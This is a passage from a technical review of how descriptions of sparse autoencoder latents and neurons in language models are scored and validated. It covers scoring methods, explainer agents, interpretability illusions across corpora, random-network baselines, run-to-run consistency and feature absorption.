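The scorer accepts two of the four activating texts and rejects three of the four inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two shares, (0.50 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625. Guessing would give 0.5. The broader description "women" would score 0.875, because the scorer would accept all four activating texts but still wrongly accept the one about Anna Bell. Only "she, her and Mrs" would score 1. If the inactive texts were all like the ones about the bridge and the pasta, "women" would also score 1, so the score depends on how close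 the inactive texts are to the description.

Fuzzing can separate words that always appear together. If every activating text contains both "she" and "nurse", and no inactive text contains either, the descriptions "she" and "nurse" get the same detection score. In fuzzing, the scorer might see "She is a nurse" once with "She" marked and once with "nurse" marked, and only a description of the pronoun would lead it to accept the first and reject the second. However, a description that names the right tokens can score well in fuzzing even if it leaves out the context they need. For example, "the word 'stop'" would do well even if the latent required "don't" before it. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both detection and fuzzing.

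They tested each description on 100 texts that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. The description of feminine pronouns quoted above scored 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, they estimated that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation.

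People also rated how well the descriptions of 81 latents fitted individual texts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The correlation was only 0.32 for embedding scoring, which takes less compute and uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to texts that do and don't activate the latent.

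### How much the test itself contributes

A scorer might find the right answers without using the description. Chen looked for such shortcuts in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive texts and 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that used only the number of marks in each text, and was given the number in inactive texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

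The models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description does better. Chen suggests reporting the score of the best such rule next to every score. Swapping descriptions between latents is another useful check. In a simulation test without the shortcuts, one scorer's mean correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with swapped ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions in that test.

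Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE. For each scoring method, they calculated the share of the variation that came from stable differences between latents. When they only reworded the descriptions, this share was 0.82 to 0.93 for detection but about 0.25 for fuzzing. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the share was below 0.2 for detection and about zero for simulation.

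Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings in one study but depended heavily on wording in the other. The studies used different models and scorers, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Still, a single fuzzing score for a single latent is weak evidence, though averages over many latents were much steadier.

### Scoring a latent without describing it

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear pattern, or that it has one and the explainer missed it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In their main test, a reader sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the fifth, the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. All five texts have some tokens marked, so the marks don't give the intruder away.

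The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activating texts came from the top of the activation range. A third of the latents scored over 80% and one in seven scored below 30%.

Language models mostly agreed with the human judges about which latents were easy. Four larger models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation was 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found only 27% of the intruders. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two humans' scores correlated at 0.87, though each latent had only three to five questions. The human judges also designed the test, so agreement with other readers could be lower.

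A second test replaces the large language model with a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. The test checks whether a new activating text lies closer to other activating texts than to inactive ones. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, the scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human intruder scores. This rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model on texts from well-described latents. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection.

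These tests show that a latent's texts have something in common, but not what it is. A high intruder score for a gender direction is therefore a reason to look for a description, but it helps little in choosing between "she" and "nurse".

### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

Delphi's explainer gets one set of examples and one attempt. A human researcher would then write new sentences and check whether they activate the latent, and several groups have built agents that do the same. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) tests and revises several hypotheses about each latent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) links each hypothesis to specific tests and records the results. In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues report that their agent's descriptions of what activates a latent scored 13.1 percentage points higher than *SAGE*'s.

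Parkhamchuk and Payne started by checking Delphi's descriptions of 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs although the latent seemed to matter for the model's output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They then built an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could write test sentences, including some meant to disprove its current hypothesis, and could strengthen a latent to see how the model's output changed. They also asked interpretability researchers to describe latents by hand with similar tools. The table gives the average scores on 27 latents.

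| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, thousands of times the estimate for Delphi, but did not improve these scores. The experts wrote the best description for only one latent.

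In some cases the scorer seems to be the reason the experts' descriptions scored lower, though the experts may also have understood the latents less well. Delphi described one latent as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% in detection. An expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's description also fits the expert's, so a scorer that applied the expert's description correctly would not miss any text it had caught with Delphi's. The expert's description could produce extra false alarms, but only if many of the inactive texts contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely. The scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently had trouble applying a longer description that was at least as accurate.

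In another case, the expert wrote that the latent predicts a next word related to applications. This description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. A description of what comes next may be correct but still do little to help a scorer decide whether a text activates the latent.

The experts were also writing for a different purpose. Parkhamchuk and Payne had asked for descriptions that cover weak activations and edge cases, define their limits and mention effects on the output. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, human descriptions scored about as well as those written by language models, so human authorship alone doesn't lower a score. The agent, meanwhile, learned to write descriptions that score well. On one latent it reworded its description 45 times to gain two percentage points, without running any further tests.

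These results don't prove that the experts were right. Their description of one latent, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% in detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate when they tested it by hand, but if the scorer had merely been unable to apply it, the score should have been around 50%. Either the scorer consistently misapplied the description or the description was wrong about most of the texts. No independent judges assessed the descriptions.

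Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that latents with no clean description limit how high the scores can go. Such a limit could explain why Delphi and the agent scored similarly, but not why the experts scored 14 to 16 points lower on the same latents. Much of that gap is more likely due to detection and fuzzing favouring short descriptions that a language model can apply easily.

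### Models that grade each other's descriptions

When one language model writes the descriptions and another grades them, an error both make can go unnoticed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two models from different companies, each testing the other's descriptions. This stops a model from grading its own wording, but the two may still share assumptions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, reintroduce human judgment. Their system shows a researcher a latent's examples, three descriptions by different language models, and each description's detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The researcher decides whether the descriptions are adequate and, if not, whether the problem is in the SAE or the explainers. A classifier learns from these decisions and labels the remaining latents.

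Three interpretability researchers each used the system for about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the five categories and the lowest and highest number of latents assigned to each.

| Category | Meaning | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The descriptions match the examples | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
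| Missed Syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70–1,187 |
| Missed Context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 243–731 |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |

A latent that activates on "she" only in medical texts but is described as "female pronouns" would be a case of Missed Context. Researchers can detect Incoherent Splitting only by comparing latents. For example, one latent activated on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. Both descriptions were accurate, so scoring each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

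All three researchers attributed most failures to the SAE, which suggests that many latents would still lack a good description even with better explainers. The exact counts are less reliable, because each researcher assigned a final category to only 85 to 106 latents and the classifier categorized the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 latents using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. The researchers' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29.

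Labels based on the scores alone reached 0.36 overall, close to the 0.37 to 0.41 of the individual researchers' complete results. But the two approaches made different mistakes. Labeling by score alone identified only 10% of the noisy latents and misclassified 58% of them as well explained, while the researchers' sessions identified 67% to 87%. Combining all three researchers' labels raised the overall figure to 0.62. The reference set is still partly circular, because one of the system's designers settled its labels after reading the reasoning of another language model, Claude Opus 4.8.

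### Explainers that read the direction itself

An explainer can also work from the direction, without seeing any examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put a direction into the explainer's input in place of a word's vector and asked what activates the direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer with the description Neuronpedia already had for that latent, then tested it on 1,550 latents it had not seen in training.

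The table compares it with two alternatives. One copies the description of the most similar latent in the training set. The other gives the direction to an untrained Llama 3.1 8B at five different strengths and keeps the best answer. The first column shows similarity to the existing description, and the others show simulation scores, all multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similarity | SAE latents | Activation vectors | Differences between activation vectors |
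|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Most similar latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained model | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Existing description | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The trained explainer scores only slightly higher than the existing descriptions on SAE latents, 45.1 against 43.3. Its larger advantage is convenience, because after training it needs no corpus search and can describe directions that have no list of examples, such as the difference between the activation vectors of two texts. After training on only 1,024 latents per layer, 0.8% of the full set, it reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on the four measures.

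The explainer works best when its own activations resemble those of the model it describes. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached a similarity of only 63.9 when it learned from scratch how to translate the smaller model's vectors into its own space. The figure rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained that translation separately.

The training descriptions limit what such an explainer can learn. De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out that labels written by people or language models are guesses about what the activations contain. If the label is "women" whenever a latent's top examples are about female nurses, the explainer will learn to make the same mistake on new directions, and nobody will have examples to check its descriptions against. The simulator that scored the descriptions was also trained on Neuronpedia's labels, so it may share some of their errors.

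The natural-language autoencoders from the previous section learn without such labels. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that their descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make these claims less frequent.

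## Patterns that depend on the corpus or appear by chance

Anyone who labels a direction from its top-activating examples assumes that the direction represents whatever those examples share. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this assumption on BERT by finding each direction's top-activating examples in several corpora. The examples from a single corpus usually shared a clear pattern, but the pattern changed from one corpus to the next, which they called an interpretability illusion.

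### Neuron 221

The main example is neuron 221, one coordinate of BERT's sentence vector. The Quora questions with the highest values for this neuron asked about the meaning of songs such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset reported events and their dates, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the top sentences from online novels, characters took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher who had searched only one of these corpora would have had little reason to doubt the label it suggested, whether "song titles", "historical events" or "characters handling objects".

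To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a random sample of Wikipedia as a fourth corpus, for a total of 624,712 sentences. They collected the ten top-activating sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions. As a baseline, they drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators from a group of six looked for patterns in each set. They knew which corpus the set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be a shared topic, phrase or length, and it had to fit at least three of the ten sentences.

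| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top of a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random draw | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top-activating sets also covered more sentences, about 6.8 of the ten compared with 5.1 in the random draws, so the annotators weren't imagining most of these patterns. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, as Szegedy and colleagues had seen in image networks. Finding a pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction is special. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

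The samples are small, with at most eight sets from neurons and twelve from random directions per corpus. By a standard approximation, the difference between 80% and 82% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so this study can't rule out that neurons are moderately better or worse than random directions. The results also varied by corpus. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 neuron sets from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only three of the six from novels.

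The choice of vector may matter too. Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT's first-token vector, called [CLS], without training the model further. BERT's original training used this vector mainly to predict whether one passage followed another, so it may summarise a sentence less well than an average over all the tokens. They ran the full experiment only on the last layer, but an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the illusion also occurs there.

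### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion first to the corpora occupying different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. For example, a Quora question about a song might have the vector (6, 1) and a Wikipedia sentence about a battle the vector (1, 6). Both score 4.9 along the direction (0.7, 0.7), and each can be the top example in its own corpus even though the sentences have nothing else in common.

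This explains why the patterns differ but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that they arise because similar sentences tend to lie close together. If a space consists of clusters, the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include several from the same cluster. They tested this by comparing two sets of dot products, those among the top sentences and those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004) but not in either Wikipedia corpus, and both averages are low. Clustering probably contributes to the patterns, but this test doesn't show that it accounts for most of them.

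A few unusual sentences also appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all places in these lists. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. So a researcher who finds nested quotation marks at the top of several neurons' lists may be reading the same sentences repeatedly. But removing the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences didn't eliminate the illusion.

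The third cause is that annotators see patterns too readily. Individual annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. They reported a pattern in 33% of their individual judgements on random sentences, which gives a rough idea of the error rate for a person working alone. Scoring descriptions on unseen texts can catch such mistakes, but a description that holds only in one corpus will still score well if the unseen texts come from that corpus.

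### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Some directions keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if it becomes steadily more common along a direction from any starting point, and dataset-level if it does so only within one corpus. Local concepts form clusters but don't become steadily more common along any direction.

The table shows the difference for an invented direction. The sentences in each corpus are sorted by projection score and divided into fifths. Each number is the percentage of sentences in a fifth that contain the concept, ordered from the lowest-scoring fifth to the highest.

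| Concept | Biographies | Novels | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | Global |
| Nursing | 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 | Dataset-level |
| Ballet | 0, 3, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Local |

If there are 10,000 biography sentences, the fifth with the highest activations contains 2,000, of which 40 concern ballet. If the top ten all come from those 40, the researcher would label the direction "ballet", although ballet is more common in the second-lowest fifth than in the highest, and "she" is the only concept that becomes more common as activation rises in both corpora.

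Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same division into fifths to look for real concept directions, with individual tokens as stand-ins for concepts. Five different numbers in random order rise or fall steadily with a probability of 2/5!, or 1.7%. Within a single corpus, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron in 23% to 30% of cases. It did so in all four corpora in 1.9% of cases. Chance alone would produce this about once in 13 million cases if the corpora were independent, so global directions exist. They are much rarer than directions that seem meaningful in one corpus.

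Even a global direction can be hard to recognise from its top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a direction that combines ten concepts. Its top ten sentences might each express a different concept, so a reader would see no pattern. Likewise, if "she" becomes steadily more common as a neuron's activation increases, the neuron's top sentences may still share something other than gender.

### The same scores from an untrained network

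Random directions in BERT are still directions in a trained model, and training placed similar sentences close together. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what happens without training. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each. In one, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained word vectors but randomised everything else, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

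They then trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write descriptions and score them by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

A high score therefore depends on the input having some structure but not necessarily on the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues suggest an explanation. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of concept directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

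$$W(Dz) = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the strengths are the same, so an SAE may still recover which concepts are present. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which this equation leaves out. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, a small random network with a nonlinear step made the vectors easier to represent with a few active latents.

The latents did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased in later layers of trained models, while in randomised models most latents continued to respond to one token or a few. An SAE trained on a random network could therefore have a latent for "she", with an accurate description and a high score, so finding the same latent in a trained model is little evidence that the model has learned anything about gender. A latent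 that responds to "she", "Mrs" and "daughter" would be better evidence, because a network with random word vectors would group these words only by chance.

Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one collection of web text, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They mention an earlier study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models. Language may make the comparison unusually hard, because many words are both rare and meaningful, and even an untrained network can tell them apart.

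In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such findings to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose signals appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had made many statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they made. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation against an explicit alternative. For a gender direction, one alternative is that a random direction or an untrained network would produce an equally convincing list of examples.

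### Whether a latent returns in another training run

A latent could also be a product of one particular training run. SAEs start from random weights, and two SAEs trained on the same data can end up with different latents. An earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of only about 30% in some cases. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far this can be reduced. They pair each latent direction $a_i$ from one run with a direction $b_{\pi(i)}$ from the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average match:

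$$\text{consistency} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\big(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

Two identical sets of directions score 1, regardless of the order of the directions within each set. If there are only two latents and their best matches have cosines of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on activation vectors from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The TopK type, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active on each token, reached a consistency of about 0.80. They chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so this figure is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. The most frequently active latents had an average cosine of 0.96 with their matches, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. A latent for a common word such as "she" is therefore more likely to reappear in another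 training run than one for a rare occupation.

They also generated a description of each latent and asked a language model to rate how similar the descriptions of matched latents were. The rating for each row is an average over 20 pairs from that row.

| Cosine between matched latents | Pairs | Similarity of descriptions (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
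| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

About 83% of the pairs are in the last row, so most latents would get a similar description after retraining. For the rest, a researcher might reach a different account of what the model represents.

A latent that doesn't reappear in another training run may still be meaningful. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. Each run recovered the features well, with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents were reasonable matches for the same feature, and each run learned a different selection of them.

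Song and colleagues warn that latents that reappear across training runs can still have plausible but wrong explanations. They kept the training text the same and varied only the randomness of training, so their measure can't show whether a latent depends on the corpus. If "she" and nursing terms usually occur together in that text, every run may learn the same mixture of the two.

### Broader corpora and different units

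The simplest response to the BERT study is to search a more varied corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, which studied feed-forward neurons that promote a particular next word. For each neuron, they took the 20 most strongly activating texts out of 10,000 from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing, so that their descriptions would hold across different contexts. They then tested their explanations on texts from another part of the Pile.

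Using several corpora addresses the objection that a single corpus is too narrow, but merging them into one ranking can hide the variety again. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of each neuron's top ten sentences in every pair of corpora. In 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other, so a merged top ten would come from one corpus alone. Keeping a separate list for each corpus avoids this and fits their recommendation to test interpretations on several datasets.

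Another reply is that neurons are the wrong thing to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, and used SAE latents instead. This answers the objection that one neuron may mix several concepts, but only partly answers the objection about corpora. Every coordinate of a BERT vector has ten highest-scoring sentences in every corpus, however little they have to do with what the coordinate represents. An SAE latent is zero on most text, so a latent for nursing might not activate at all in a corpus about chess, and the researcher would get an empty list instead of a misleading one. But if "she" and "nurse" occur together in every corpus, switching to SAE latents doesn't show which of them matters. Using SAE latents also doesn't answer the objection about chance, since Heap and colleagues obtained high-scoring latents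 from random networks.

### The 2026 debate about neurons with one main job

Several researchers have returned to neurons. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, which removes one reason for preferring SAEs. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Cammarata also started the 2023 OpenAI project that had GPT-4 describe neurons, in which about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

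Cammarata attributes the change partly to better tools and newer models and partly to a different view of what counts as unrelated. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might call the neuron polysemantic without seeing how each use led to the next during training. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

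The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It grouped each neuron's activations by how the neuron interacts with other parts of the network. Most neurons had only one such group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic. Given descriptions of the neurons, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron, and could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A pattern that an annotator had only imagined in ten sentences wouldn't allow this, so the results are a good answer to the objection about annotators. However, the 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easier task than separating texts about women from texts about nurses.

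Another approach is to describe what a neuron adds to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its examples, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. They found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

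Shone and Dunlap list the BERT finding among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. Their approach avoids part of the problem. A feed-forward neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, whatever the corpus, so they can describe that vector without a list of top examples. The description doesn't show which texts activate the neuron, so the problem remains for anyone who wants to know whether "she" or "nurse" does. Top examples can still help researchers choose neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons partly by their top-activating passages, and these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

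The recent claims also concern a different kind of neuron from the BERT results. Goodfire studies neurons inside feed-forward layers, as do Shone and Dunlap. Neuron 221 is a coordinate of BERT's final-layer vector, to which every layer contributes, and thousands of feed-forward neurons can add to its value. Even if each of those neurons has a single function, their total may reflect many functions, so the 90% estimate and the BERT results can both be correct.

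Critics have questioned how widely Goodfire's results apply. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. These counts don't show whether each neuron has only one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

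The objection about corpora applies more directly, because a count of a neuron's functions can include only those that occur in the texts searched. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions depend on, and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one function in ordinary web text might have others in such texts.

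## What the strongest examples leave out

Even in a single, well-chosen corpus, the top-activating examples are a small and unusual part of the text that activates a latent. Suppose a latent activates on 10,000 passages, and the 20 that activate it most strongly all contain "she". The label "she" fits all 20, but only 3,000 of the 10,000 passages contain the word. The table sorts these hypothetical passages by activation and divides them into fifths.

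| Fifth of the passages | Average activation | Contain "she" | Contain nursing terms but not "she" | Contain neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 10 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Second | 5 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Third | 3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Weakest | 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| All | 4 | 30% | 47% | 23% |

"Nursing terms" would fit more of the passages than "she" does, but someone who read only the top 20 might never consider it. The list contains no texts that fail to activate the latent, so it can't show whether "she" always activates it or which similar texts don't. It also doesn't show how the latent affects the model's output.

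### Weaker activations

Paulo and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples affects the descriptions of more than 500 SAE latents. They gave the explainer either the most strongly activating passages, a random sample of all activating passages, or a sample spread evenly across the activation range. The table shows the median scores of the resulting descriptions.

| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
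|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread across the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Sampling more widely improved fuzzing and detection scores slightly but lowered embedding scores. Descriptions based on the strongest passages worked better for ruling out inactive texts, but they missed more of the weakly activating ones. Paulo and colleagues could see these misses only because they tested the descriptions on passages from every tenth of the activation range, not just the strongest.

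The choice of examples can matter much more for individual latents. From one latent's strongest passages, the explainer wrote that it responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From a wider sample, the explainer added related words such as "cushion", "buff" and the name "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest passages were clearly about food, and the description based on them scored 0.89. From the wider sample, the explainer wrote a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

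How much these misses matter depends on how much weight weak activations deserve. In the SAE's reconstruction, an activation of 10 counts 20 times as much as one of 0.5. Suppose that, within each fifth of the invented passages, those with and without "she" have the same average activation. The share of the total activation that comes from passages with "she" is then

$$\frac{0.75 \cdot 10 + 0.35 \cdot 5 + 0.20 \cdot 3 + 0.10 \cdot 1.5 + 0.10 \cdot 0.5}{10 + 5 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.5} \approx 0.50,$$

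compared with 30% when every passage counts equally. The finding by Tigges and colleagues that a model loses little when its weakest neuron activations are switched off also supports giving strong activations more weight.

However, a model can combine weak activations. If a later layer responds to a weak "female" activation together with a weak "hospital" one, a researcher who has described only the strong activations of each latent can't explain the result. Several weak activations could even jointly represent something that none of the latents represents strongly. Favouring strong activations is reasonable for a short label. But a researcher who wants to know whether a direction responds to occupation needs to look at the lower fifths too, because most of the nursing terms in the invented case are there.

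### Similar texts that fail to activate the latent

A latent might fail to activate on texts that closely resemble its top examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on such texts, and they estimate it without writing a description of the latent. For each latent, they collect 15 short passages from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the passages that activate it most strongly, and the other five are a random sample that favours stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini reads the passages and writes ten similar ones. If seven of these activate the latent, its estimated sensitivity is 0.7.

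Most of the 2,061 latents tested, from an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, scored well. However, of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

These failures could mean that GPT-4.1-mini imitated the passages badly. To check, Tian and colleagues took 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent and mixed them with real activating passages and texts written for other latents. Annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared each text with the latent's examples without knowing its source. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real activating passages as indistinguishable from the examples.

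The language model and the annotators may still have missed the same subtle condition. If a latent activates on "she" only in sentences about the past, a present-tense sentence containing "she" could seem to match the examples but not activate the latent. Even then, a description based on what people notice in the examples would make wrong predictions.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages exclude rare latents and those that stopped activating when the researchers shortened the passages. The two filters removed 51% of the sampled latents from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, so the averages mostly describe common latents that need little context.

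### Feature absorption

A latent's strongest examples can miss exceptions caused by feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this in latents that detect a word's first letter, because the correct answer is always known. One latent for Gemma 2 2B activates on most tokens that start with S, and its top examples would suggest the label "starts with S". But it doesn't activate on "short", where a second latent that responds to variants of that word activates instead.

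The second latent also encodes that the word starts with S. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant once Chanin and colleagues had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

The sparsity penalty used to train SAEs explains why this happens. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of length 1 and present with strength 1. The SAE can represent their sum with two latents or with one:

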